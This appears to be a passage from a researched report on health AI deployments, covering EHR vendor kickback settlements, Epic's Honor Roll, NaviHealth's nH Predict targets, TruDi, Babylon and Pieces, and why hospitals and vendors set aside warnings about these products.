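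A dozen success stories would look much the same whether or not Epic's product worked. To judge them, a buyer needs to know how many hospitals used the product and what happened at the rest. Epic's success figures may reflect more than luck, but the MetroHealth trial is better evidence in the product's favour.

### Vendors accused of paying for praise

According to the US Department of Justice, some vendors of health record software paid their customers to recommend it. The department brought three such cases, partly under the Anti-Kickback Statute, which bans paying people to buy or recommend things that federal health programmes pay for. These cases concern record systems, mostly in doctors' practices, rather than prediction models. A fourth case, against Practice Fusion, involved payments for the advice its software gave doctors.

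| Company | Year | Settlement | Did the company admit the kickbacks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eClinicalWorks | 2017 | $155 million | No |
| Practice Fusion | 2020 | $145 million | Yes, for one opioid alert; not for 13 other alerts |
| athenahealth | 2021 | $18.25 million | No |
| NextGen | 2023 | $31 million | No |

The eClinicalWorks settlement was mainly about certification. In the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims*, officials alleged that the company had cheated on the test that certified its software for federal subsidies. The company knew in advance which 16 drug codes would be tested, and its staff typed only those into the program instead of giving it access to the full database. A cautious buyer who ignored the references and trusted the official certificate could therefore also have been misled.

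The Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* against eClinicalWorks alleges that the company paid customers for recommendations. A customer could earn up to $500 for each clinician who signed up on its referral and up to $250 for speaking to a prospective buyer. Customers who hosted a visit received a fee based on the size of the visiting practice. For both calls and visits, the company could pay more if the prospect bought the software. It tracked how well its references performed, and in its customer lists it marked customers who would not speak well of the product as "not referenceable".

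The sums were small. By its own estimate, eClinicalWorks paid at least $392,000 in referral and site-visit fees from 2011 into 2015, and the referral programme brought in less than 5% of new customers. The law firm Ropes & Gray offered a partial defence in *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017), writing that modest referral payments were open and common in the industry. eClinicalWorks disputed the allegations and maintained that its referral programme, which it had ended, had been lawful, according to Health Data Management's *Feds fine eClinicalWorks $155M for EHR performance issues*.

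The athenahealth case was entirely about marketing. In *Electronic Health Records Technology Vendor to Pay $18.25 Million*, the Department of Justice alleged that the company took customers and prospects on free trips to events such as the Masters golf tournament and the Kentucky Derby, and that it paid vendors that were discontinuing their own products to refer their customers to it.

Athenahealth paid much higher referral fees than eClinicalWorks. The press release gives them as up to $3,000 for each new client, but the Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* lists them per doctor: $3,000 for each of the first ten doctors in a practice, $1,000 for each of the next ten and $750 for each one after that. A customer that brought in a practice of 25 doctors would have earned $43,750, however little time it spent talking to the practice. The government counted more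 than 2,000 leads and at least 750 new practices.

Some invited guests declined because the trips had no business purpose. The government also alleged that athenahealth knew about the eClinicalWorks settlement and responded in 2018 by renaming its referral programme "Introductions", without changing how it worked. The company said it admitted no wrongdoing, according to JD Supra.

NextGen's alleged scheme came closest to buying testimony. The Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2023) alleged that members of the company's Premiere Reference Program had to agree to "be a positive showcase". A member who hosted a visit earned a credit only if the visitor bought within a few months. The credit was usually 2% of the sale and never more than $10,000. NextGen allegedly did not tell visitors about this arrangement. Members also often got faster technical support, so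 a hospital might have worried that a frank answer would put that support at risk as well as the credit. The company spent about $1 million on its reference and referral programmes between January 2011 and July 2017.

The government accused NextGen of cheating on certification as well. It quoted employees who called the company's method "smoke & mirrors" and objected that it amounted to faking the certification. Managers went ahead, allegedly because a delay would hurt sales. The Department of Justice noted in *Electronic Health Records Vendor NextGen Healthcare Inc. to Pay $31 Million* that the claims were only allegations, with no determination of liability. Commins (2023) reported in *NextGen Will Pay $31M to Settle False Claims Allegations* that NextGen denied the claims and said it had settled to avoid a long and costly lawsuit.

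Smaller or less detailed cases involved similar allegations. CareCloud paid $3.8 million in 2021 over claims that it gave customers cash for recommendations and barred them from passing on negative information, according to Bloomberg Law's *Health Tech Firm to Pay $3.8 Million to Settle Kickback Claims* (2021). Greenway paid $57.25 million (Department of Justice, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million to Settle False Claims*) to settle allegations that included paying users to recommend its software.

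The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* describes how drug companies paid Practice Fusion, an electronic health records vendor. The company admitted that it had asked for and received nearly $1 million from an opioid maker to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Practice Fusion had promoted the deal to the opioid maker as a good return on investment.

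The alert was clinical decision support, and doctors who saw it had no reason to suspect that a sales team had helped write it. The government alleged that Practice Fusion made 13 similar deals with drug companies, which Practice Fusion did not admit. In some of these deals, the government said, the drug companies chose the medical guidelines behind an alert, decided which patients would trigger it or drafted its text. Allscripts, which bought Practice Fusion in 2018, said the settlement concerned conduct from before the purchase, according to KFF Health News' *Health Tech Company Resolves Allegations It Helped Set Up System*. However, officials said doctors wrote prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019.

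### Why the Honor Roll is a different case

None of these complaints alleges wrongdoing by Epic. Under the Honor Roll, Epic pays hospitals for how they set up and maintain their own systems, whereas the other vendors allegedly paid customers to bring in new buyers, often only if the buyer signed. Nothing published about the Honor Roll suggests that hospitals have to praise Epic or host visitors, and Michigan's researchers plainly felt free to criticise it.

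The Honor Roll is also more open. Hospitals announce their grants, and Temple Health gave the $418,000 figure in a press release. Any hospital thinking of buying from Epic could find out about the programme, whereas NextGen's visitors allegedly believed they were talking to an ordinary customer. Patients could still be misled, because Temple's release calls the award a "national recognition" and links it to better quality of care, so they could easily take it for an independent judgement of the hospital.

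Epic's payments are far larger, though. FMOL Health's grant for 2026 was three-quarters of what NextGen allegedly spent on all its references in six and a half years. A grant that large could well affect which features a hospital switches on. Even if this is legal, it matters for evidence, because every hospital that adopts a sepsis model to qualify for a grant raises the adoption count, which the next buyer may take as a sign that the model works.

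### What buyers learn from each other

Hospitals still have good reason to call each other about products they might buy. A published AUROC doesn't measure how long installation takes, whether the vendor answers the phone or how nurses feel about the alerts after six months. Another customer with no stake in the sale is often the only source for that information.

Saint Louis University Hospital, for example, replaced its old alert, based on the SIRS checklist, with Epic's model. A doctor there told Aquino, a reporter, that the old alert "fired all the time" and that staff had "pop-up fatigue". Many hospitals had the same complaint about SIRS alerts and would have wanted to know how the change went.

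The hospital also passed on Epic's own performance figures in CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019). The model's PPV was 16% at a threshold of 4 and 50% at a threshold of 40. Readers of this trade article could have learned, two years before the Michigan study, that about five in six alerts would be false at the lower threshold. The 16% figure is close to the 12% PPV that Michigan found at a threshold of 6, and Epic deserves credit for giving it to customers.

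The article also shows the limits of relying on a secondhand account. It reports that 93% of unflagged patients did not have sepsis at a threshold of 4, and 97% at a threshold of 40. That share should normally fall as the threshold rises, because more septic patients go unflagged, so someone may have swapped the two numbers. A buyer with Epic's original report could have checked them.

Reference customers are most useful when the buyer finds them without the vendor's help and asks about failures as well as successes. Hospitals that tried a product and gave it up are especially worth calling, but a vendor has little reason to suggest them. The Danish hospital that rejected Watson for Oncology never published its trial, but another European hospital could have learned about it by calling it.

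## In which other deployments were warnings reportedly set aside?

Norden's slides are rare evidence of a dated warning from inside the company that sold the product. Four other health AI products drew warnings or challenges, but the evidence is more mixed. For nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need nursing-home care, reporters obtained internal messages and performance targets. For TruDi, which guides surgeons' instruments, the claim of an ignored warning comes from a lawsuit. A hospital doctor spent years publicising the mistakes of Babylon Health's symptom checker before the British regulator told him it shared his concerns. Pieces Technologies settled with Texas over the error rate it advertised for its note-writing software, but no warning from inside the company has become public.

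### nH Predict: how a forecast became a target

In May 2020 UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought NaviHealth for $2.5 billion. NaviHealth manages older people's care after they leave hospital, much of it in nursing homes. It works for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to federal Medicare insurance for people aged 65 and over. The government pays these plans a set amount per member, so a plan saves money when a patient goes home sooner.

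In a four-part STAT series, Ross and Herman (2023) described NaviHealth's algorithm. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to eat with a spoon or get to the toilet. The software compares the patient with 6 million others in a database and predicts a length of stay and a discharge date. For a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it predicted a 17-day stay.

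A weak point of the algorithm is that it was trained on how long earlier patients stayed, not how long they needed to stay. Some left because their money or insurance ran out. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that the software was "basically learning all the inequalities of our current system". NaviHealth has published no study of how accurate the predictions are.

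In 2021, NaviHealth's own clinical staff complained in messages reviewed by STAT that the company was cutting off payment for patients they had marked as not ready to leave. At least two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. Staff said one of the company's doctors kept overturning their recommendations. A supervisor replied that this doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and told them to keep documenting their cases. A senior clinical manager later told STAT that the company was unaware of the complaints, although at least one supervisor had replied to them.

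The company then gave case managers less room to disagree with the algorithm. Their 2022 target was to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days, and the company tightened this to less than 1% for 2023. The target applied to each case manager's patients as a group, so if the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stay was supposed to be under 101 days.

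A hypothetical example shows how tight the 1% target was. Suppose a case manager has 27 patients at a time and the algorithm predicts 17 days for each. That makes about 580 patients and 9,860 predicted days a year, so the target allows 99 extra days. Suppose also that the predictions are right on average, but the time each patient needs varies around them with a standard deviation of six days. The yearly total then has a standard deviation of 6 × √580, or about 145 days, which is more than the 99 allowed.

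| Average error in the predictions | Chance of missing the 3% target | Chance of missing the 1% target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | 25% |
| One day too short | 98% | More than 99% |

Even with unbiased predictions, a case manager who let every patient stay exactly as long as necessary would miss the 1% target about one year in four. If the predictions were one day too short, the target would be almost impossible to meet without sending people home early. NaviHealth has published no accuracy figures, so outsiders can't tell which row is closer to the truth.

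The 2023 target also counted "short stays", in which a patient goes home early or soon returns to hospital. This made the target somewhat easier for case managers to meet. Presumably, a patient who got worse and went back to hospital after three days also helped them meet it.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and former case manager, told STAT that NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing its performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. Lynch is the only former employee in that article who gave her name. Two others told similar stories anonymously, and the documents confirm that the target existed.

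UnitedHealth denied that NaviHealth used the tool to refuse care or rewarded employees for doing so. The company said medical directors make every decision to refuse coverage, following Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care.

Case managers assembled the records and decided whether to ask for more time, so pressure on them could affect the outcome even if the company is right that a doctor always formally made the decision. In at least one case, a doctor also relied on the prediction directly. The algorithm predicted 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. A NaviHealth medical director cited that figure in arguing that she no longer qualified, and two days later her insurer refused further payment. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative"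 and found that it owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. Her case dates from 2019, before UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth, and her plan belonged to a different insurer.

There is a reasonable case for the software. Nursing homes have long made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, and most people would rather recover at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. Several former employees found the algorithm helpful for understanding what a patient needed, and objected only to how managers used it. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites studies in which Medicare Advantage patients used less of this care and did at least as well as other patients. Those studies mostly used data from 2018 or earlier, before the targets were introduced.

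Ross and Herman report that NaviHealth tightened the targets under Patrick Conway, a former Medicare chief clinician who ran the UnitedHealth unit that included NaviHealth. UnitedHealth declined to make him available for an interview. The published documents do not show whether he saw the 2021 complaints.

### What the denial figures can and cannot show

Senate staff, who had access to more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers, found that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. These refusals concerned admission to a facility, whereas the 1% target concerned how long patients stayed there, so the figures don't show that nH Predict caused the increase. The staff wrote that the data were troubling whether software or people had made the decisions.

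The documents do show one committee's reasoning about a different tool. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. Minutes record that reviews became faster and that refusals rose, because the process was "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". The committee tentatively approved the model the following month. Its explanation could be correct, and doctors could have tested it by checking a sample of the new refusals without knowing what the model had recommended.

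Newer figures come from two reports that the US health department's inspector general published in June 2026, based on prior authorization requests from June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, the nursing homes that provide rehabilitation. According to a summary by the American Hospital Association, NaviHealth handled half of these requests and refused 14%, compared with 11% at insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the NaviHealth refusals that patients or their providers appealed.

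That reversal rate suggests many of the original refusals were wrong. It doesn't mean that 97% of all refusals were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and an appeal may include records that the first reviewer never saw.

In a July letter, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that NaviHealth refused skilled care to patients who already lived in nursing homes more than three times as often as to other members. Ross and Herman had reported in December 2023 that NaviHealth had barred its frontline reviewers from approving care for most of these patients. The reviewers had to pass such requests to company doctors, who almost always refused them, according to one current and one former employee. NaviHealth said the cases were complex enough to need a doctor. It lifted the restriction in November 2023, but the gap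 in refusal rates remained seven months later.

The senators also wrote that UnitedHealthcare had refused 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. The high refusal rate may be scandalous, but nH Predict probably did not cause it. In the lawsuit over the algorithm, UnitedHealth gave sworn evidence that NaviHealth does not use it for those hospitals, and the judge found that the plaintiffs had offered nothing to contradict this.

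### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Patients and the estates of patients who had died, including Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining claims are contract claims. The plaintiffs say software made decisions that UnitedHealth's coverage documents promised "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make.

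The plaintiffs could therefore win if nH Predict replaced the doctors and lose if doctors really did decide, whether or not the algorithm is accurate. The court may never rule on its accuracy.

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth could still reveal who knew what about its nH Predict algorithm. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to produce documents on the algorithm's goals and on whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care, and of what its internal AI Review Board said about nH Predict. The court did not require the source code or the underlying data. The deadline was April 29, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

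UnitedHealth Group called the central allegation false in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, and noted that no fact witness had yet been deposed. On September 1, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts. Three days later, UnitedHealth Group again denied nearly every allegation in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), but confirmed that it had not covered the care Lokken received after the refusal. The court has not ruled on whether the algorithm replaced doctors or whether the case can proceed for all affected patients.

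### TruDi: an alleged warning from a paid adviser

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the system now used machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and draws the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* compared the reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received before and after this change. The FDA received eight reports in about three years without AI, one of them about an injury. It received at least 100 in roughly four years with AI, describing injuries to at least ten people. In one case a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

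The number of reports per year rose about ninefold, but Reuters does not say how many operations used TruDi in each period. If surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation did not change. The FDA also warns that it may receive several reports about one incident, and that reports alone cannot establish a cause. The number of reports may also differ greatly from the number of failures. Medtronic, which makes heart monitors with AI, reviewed 16 reports that its devices had missed abnormal rhythms and concluded that only one was a real miss, though it was judging its own product.

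According to most of the TruDi injury reports, the system misled surgeons about where their instruments were. Tracking instruments is a navigation system's basic job, and TruDi presumably did it before the 2021 update. Acclarent described the AI as labelling anatomy and planning routes, so a tracking error could have nothing to do with the AI unless the update also changed the tracking. To find out, investigators would need the system's logs from each operation or a test of the old and new software on the same scans.

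The two stroke patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, are suing in Texas. The same surgeon, Marc Dean, operated on both, in June 2022 and May 2023. Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent's president, Jeff Hopkins, wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool", and that Dean warned him and the company that there were "issues that needed to be resolved". Acclarent then allegedly lowered its safety standards to get the product out quickly and set a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of the new technology.

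Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning, because a court order keeps the supporting material secret. Hopkins did not respond to its questions, and Dean's lawyer said he could not comment. The 80% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what it measured. Mislabeling one structure in five would be less alarming if the goal applied to a minor feature that surgeons always check.

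Dean was also a consultant to Acclarent, which paid him more than $550,000 between 2014 and 2024, including at least $135,000 for work on TruDi. If he did warn the company, he still used the system in both operations. Perhaps he believed that Acclarent had fixed the problems, or perhaps he never thought they were dangerous.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to any injury. Both lawsuits were continuing when Reuters published its investigation in 2026. The injuries are serious and there are enough reports to justify an independent inquiry, but the allegation that managers overrode a surgeon's warning remains untested.

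### Babylon: a critic the company called a troll

Babylon Health, a London company, offered a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms, suggested possible causes and advised them whether to see a doctor. Patients used it without a clinician to catch its mistakes.

In June 2018 Babylon announced that its AI had scored 81% on sample questions from the exam that British doctors take to become general practitioners, compared with an average pass mark of 72% over the previous five years. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which runs the exam, called the comparison dubious because the questions came from revision materials and might not match the real test. Exam questions also supply the relevant facts in medical language, whereas a symptom checker must get them from a worried person who may leave something out.

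Alongside the announcement, Babylon published a study comparing its system with seven doctors on written cases. In The Lancet that November, Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong wrote that doctors, rather than the intended users, had entered the information, and that one doctor's poor results had skewed the comparison in Babylon's favour. They saw no convincing evidence that the system would perform better than doctors in realistic conditions, and thought it might do much worse. Coiera had found similar faults that year in a study of Watson for Oncology.

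The most persistent critic was David Watkins, a cancer specialist in the National Health Service, who from 2017 posted recordings of the chatbot's errors under the name Dr Murphy. In a 2019 example, a 59-year-old smoker reported sudden chest pain and nausea. The chatbot raised the possibility of a heart attack if the user was a man, but suggested a panic attack or depression if the user was a woman.

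Forbes reported in late 2018 that doctors working for Babylon had also raised concerns about the chatbot's safety. This account relied largely on unnamed current and former staff. Babylon's managers continued to promote the product.

When Watkins identified himself publicly in February 2020, Babylon called him a troll and said he had run about 2,400 tests, complained about fewer than 100 and found 20 real errors. That is less than 1% of the tests, but this rate is a poor measure of the risk to patients. Watkins was looking for failures, so his tests were not a fair sample of ordinary use. But a single repeatable error affects every patient who enters the same symptoms, and it can be fatal if it misses a heart attack.

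Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, told Watkins in a December 2020 letter that his concerns were valid and that it shared them. By then he had been raising the problem for more than three years. The letter is much stronger evidence than an allegation, but it was not a formal finding that the chatbot had harmed anyone. Babylon collapsed in 2023 for financial reasons.

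### Pieces: an error rate below one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment for the staff caring for them. Such software can hallucinate, meaning it writes something the patient's record does not support. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000.

The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces and announced a settlement in September 2024. His office said that at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data in real time, and that its accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled those hospitals. Pieces paid no penalty, but agreed that when it advertises such figures, it will either explain what they mean and how it calculated them or hire an independent auditor to check them.

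Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its error rate accurately. It also objected that the settlement contained nothing about its products being unsafe. No court tested either side's account, and the state did not publish an error rate of its own.

The advertised figure would have been very hard to prove. If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of less than one in 100,000, they would have to check 300,000 summaries without finding any severe errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time reviewer. A company could use software to check the summaries, but then it would need to show how many errors the software misses.

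The rate also depends on what the company counts as a "severe" hallucination. If it counts only invented statements, the rate will exclude a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy, even though that omission could kill a patient.

Of the four cases, Pieces is the weakest example of an ignored warning, because no employee or customer has publicly described one. It still belongs with the others because hospitals had little way to check the number they were given.

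| | nH Predict | TruDi | Babylon | Pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning from inside | Yes, in messages STAT reviewed | Alleged in a lawsuit | Reported by Forbes, mostly from unnamed staff | None known |
| Figure that was hard to interpret or check | Predicted days of care | 80% accuracy goal (alleged) | 81% on exam questions | Fewer than 1 severe error in 100,000 |
| Official action | Senate and inspector general's reports on denials; no ruling on the algorithm | Injury reports to the FDA, which do not establish a cause | Regulator shared the critic's concerns | Settlement without a penalty |
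| Harm to patients | Judges ordered payment in individual cases; families describe injuries | Two strokes; cause disputed | None officially established | None alleged |
| Company's reply | Doctors make the decisions | No evidence that AI caused injuries | Few real errors among thousands of tests | The advertised rate was accurate |

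## Why did people with doubts not stop these products?

Some people with doubts did stop these products, but only at their own hospitals. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that Epic's first sepsis model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. A Danish hospital rejected Watson for Oncology after trying it. A hospital that drops a product protects only its own patients, and it has no duty to warn the vendor's other customers.

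### Pressures on the vendor's staff

Norden held a senior post at Watson Health but still had to persuade other managers before anything could change. No published record shows that he or any other clinician at IBM could block a release or a sale.

The managers Norden complained to in June 2017 would have found it awkward to agree with him, because that would have meant contradicting what the head of the division was telling the press that month. In INSEAD's *Challenges in Commercial Deployment of AI* (2023), a business-school case study, Timo Vuori describes senior managers claiming that Watson would soon surpass the sharpest doctors.

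Norden also warned that a rigorous study could badly hurt the business. A vendor can reach that conclusion without believing its product is bad, as an invented example shows. Suppose it sells an untested product for $20 million a year, and a trial would cost $5 million. A good result would raise sales to $25 million a year, and a bad one would end them. Over five years, the vendor would gain $25 million from a good result or lose $100 million from a bad one, before paying for the trial. The trial is therefore worth running only if the vendor is at least 84% sure of a good result. An executive who thinks the chance is 70% will skip it. If hospitals refused to buy anything untested, the same trial would be worth running at a 4% chance of a good result.

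Epic, by contrast, charged nothing for its sepsis model, so it had no direct sales to lose. Casey Ross of STAT still concluded in 2021 that Epic's business goals, including preserving its market dominance, clashed with the need for independent review. Mind Matters' *An Epic Failure* (2021) quotes the passage. Adoption of the model could help Epic sell its records software, but no published Epic document shows a target for the model or an executive weighing such a target against its accuracy.

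NaviHealth gave its case managers personal performance targets, so one who thought a patient needed another week in a nursing home had to weigh that judgement against their own target.

### Pressures on the hospital's staff

Federal agencies judge US hospitals on their sepsis rates, as the University of Michigan pointed out when its researchers tested Epic's model. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which writes international treatment guidelines, strongly recommends screening inpatients for sepsis, and Wong and colleagues say this led to the broad adoption of automated alerts. Neither the agencies nor the guideline required hospitals to use Epic's model, but a doctor who wanted to turn it off would have been asked what the hospital would do about sepsis instead, and having no automated alert would have been hard to defend.

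The two kinds of error also have very different consequences for managers. When an alert misses a patient who dies, managers know who was harmed, and the family may sue. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, and nobody tracks the total.

A tool inside the record system needs no separate purchase, so there may never be a meeting at which someone could object. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 90% of hospitals using Epic, the market-leading record system, had predictive AI in 2024, compared with 50% of other hospitals. Epic's customers differ from other hospitals in size and wealth, but Richwine and colleagues adjusted for such differences in the 2025 survey and still found Epic hospitals 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI.

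Vendors' secrecy made doubts harder to confirm. Karandeep Singh became curious about the vendors' tools after Michigan's health system asked him to chair a committee on machine learning. The vendors disclosed little about how these worked or performed, and no independent party had validated the sepsis model Michigan was licensed to use, according to Wired's account in Healthcare Innovation. Glenn Cohen complained to STAT that Epic had not published the process behind its algorithms.

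Secrecy is only part of the explanation, because a hospital can test a model without knowing its formula. Michigan's researchers compared the scores with what happened to the patients, and any Epic customer with the model switched on had both kinds of data. None of these accounts quotes an Epic contract that barred a hospital from publishing such a test, and both Michigan and UCHealth published theirs. Most hospitals lacked someone with the time, skill and responsibility to make the comparison.

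Employees also find it harder to object when their leaders have publicly praised a purchase, as happened at MD Anderson, where the president supported the Advisor. An employee who raises even a purely technical objection is then also criticising the boss's judgement.

### How many hospitals test their models

In a 2025 Health Affairs study, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. About 65% used predictive models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that 61% of those hospitals had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

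Some of the other 39% of hospitals probably tested a few of their models. The 61% is close to the figure that Chang and colleagues, who work for the federal health department, reported for hospitals that had tested "all or most" of their models. They put hospitals that had tested only a few in a separate category.

| Hospitals that use predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
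| Tested only some or a few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored all or most models after installation | Not asked | 58% |

In 2024, 82% had tested at least one model for accuracy. Another 15% said they did not know, which leaves about 3% that said they had tested none. The "don't know" answers are more worrying because the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's IT.

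Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the 2024 answers to count how many hospitals tested their predictive models for accuracy, tested them for bias and monitored them after installation. Fewer than half of hospitals with predictive models (47%) did all three for most or all of them, while 33% did none of the three that consistently.

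Hospitals that build their own models are more likely to test models, which Nong and colleagues attribute to building and testing requiring similar skills. Hospitals that depend on their health record vendor test less. But Chang and colleagues found more testing among customers of the leading vendor. These findings can both be true, since that vendor's customers include many large hospitals with data scientists as well as small ones that use whatever models come with the software.

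These figures probably make the hospitals look better than they were. About half of those invited in 2024 responded, and they reported on themselves. A hospital that found a PPV of 12% and left the alert running would count as having tested it. The surveys also come too late to show what hospitals did between 2017 and 2021, when Epic's first version was spreading. The evidence for those years is mainly testimony. Michael Pencina, who directs Duke University's AI health programme, told STAT, "Our naiveté has enabled this kind of behavior." In the same interview, which Duke AI Health quotes, he said that health systems should stop accepting tools just because a vendor can deliver them easily.

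### What UCHealth did with its nurses' complaints

The best-documented case of a hospital acting on its staff's doubts comes from UCHealth, the Colorado hospital group that published an early test of Epic's model. By 2019 one of its hospitals had a system that alerted bedside nurses to possible sepsis. Nurses saw an alert only when they had that patient's record open, so it could go unseen for hours. Nicole Huntley, a sepsis coordinator, said in CU School of Medicine's *Closer Monitoring Reduces Sepsis Death* (2019) that the system "created a lot of noise for bedside nurses". She did not say whether the alerts came from Epic's model or an older score.

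UCHealth's data scientists customised two Epic models, one for sepsis and one for general deterioration, to predict up to 12 hours ahead that a patient would deteriorate. They defined deterioration as an unplanned move to intensive care, an unexpected death, or cardiac or respiratory arrest. The hospital's leaders had to choose between more false alarms and more missed patients. "Our leadership team said, 'Don't miss anything,'" CT Lin, the chief medical information officer, recalled in UCHealth's *Artificial intelligence and human skill combine to help patients avoid ICU* (2022).

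The system then flagged 61 patients a day, of whom one or two deteriorated. If two did, there were about 30 false alarms for each true one. Bjarnason's *AI in healthcare* reports that Lin gave STAT the same ratio in 2022. Michigan's ratio of seven to one is not comparable, because it counted sepsis at any later point in the stay. At five minutes each, 61 checks take about five hours of nursing time a day.

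A three-month pilot brought no improvement. When Lin and his colleagues showed the results to the ward staff, the staff said they were fully occupied with patients who were already sick and had no time for someone who might be sick in 12 hours, The Colorado Sun (2023) reported. Some nurses were so busy that they wrote vital signs on their arms and typed them in at the end of the shift. The model therefore received those readings late, and a burst of alerts arrived at the end of the day.

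Managers kept the sensitive threshold but sent the alerts to a remote team of one critical-care doctor and four critical-care nurses, who cover 12 hospitals around the clock. The team now checks each flagged patient's chart, sometimes looks into the room by camera, and calls the ward only if worried. Bedside nurses found this hard at first because they were used to more control, according to Healthcare Innovation's *The 2021 Innovator Awards First-Place Winning Team*. Members of the remote team introduced themselves to the wards at shift changes, which Bjarnason thinks was essential to building trust.

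UCHealth reports that a patient flagged by both the software and a nurse has a better than even chance of deteriorating, which it calls a 30-fold gain in accuracy. That roughly matches a starting rate of one in 61, since 30 times 1.6% is 49%. But the reported chance covers only the patients the nurses decided to act on. UCHealth does not report how many of the patients they dismissed then deteriorated, and a filter can raise the share of flagged patients who deteriorate by letting fewer people through.

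The hospital also says that the time to give fluids fell from 96 minutes to 19, and the time to give antibiotics from 94 to 45. These figures are more persuasive than its estimates of lives saved, which were 211 a year in 2022 and 375 a year in 2023, because it describes no comparison group for those estimates. Sepsis deaths were already falling before the remote team covered the whole system. In 2019 the University of Colorado Hospital credited several years of staff training, faster pharmacy work and the earlier alert with saving 93 lives a year.

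A group in New Jersey later had a similar experience with Epic's deterioration model, which it connected to rapid response teams at 11 hospitals. According to *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026), mortality among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The unadjusted rates imply 24% lower odds of death, but the researchers' adjusted figure was 18%, so differences between the patients explain some of the fall.

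The complaint at UCHealth was unusually easy to act on. After the pilot failed, managers asked the staff why, and they could fix the workload without first settling whether the model was any good. They also had money for staff. Filling four nursing posts day and night takes about 19 full-time nurses working 36 hours a week, before allowing for holidays. A small hospital with the same alert and the same complaints could not have done this, and realistically could only have raised the alert's threshold or switched it off.

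### Three theories of why warnings fail

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite engineers' warnings about the rubber O-rings that sealed its booster rockets. The rings had given trouble on earlier flights, but the shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to regard the trouble as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people depart from a standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard.

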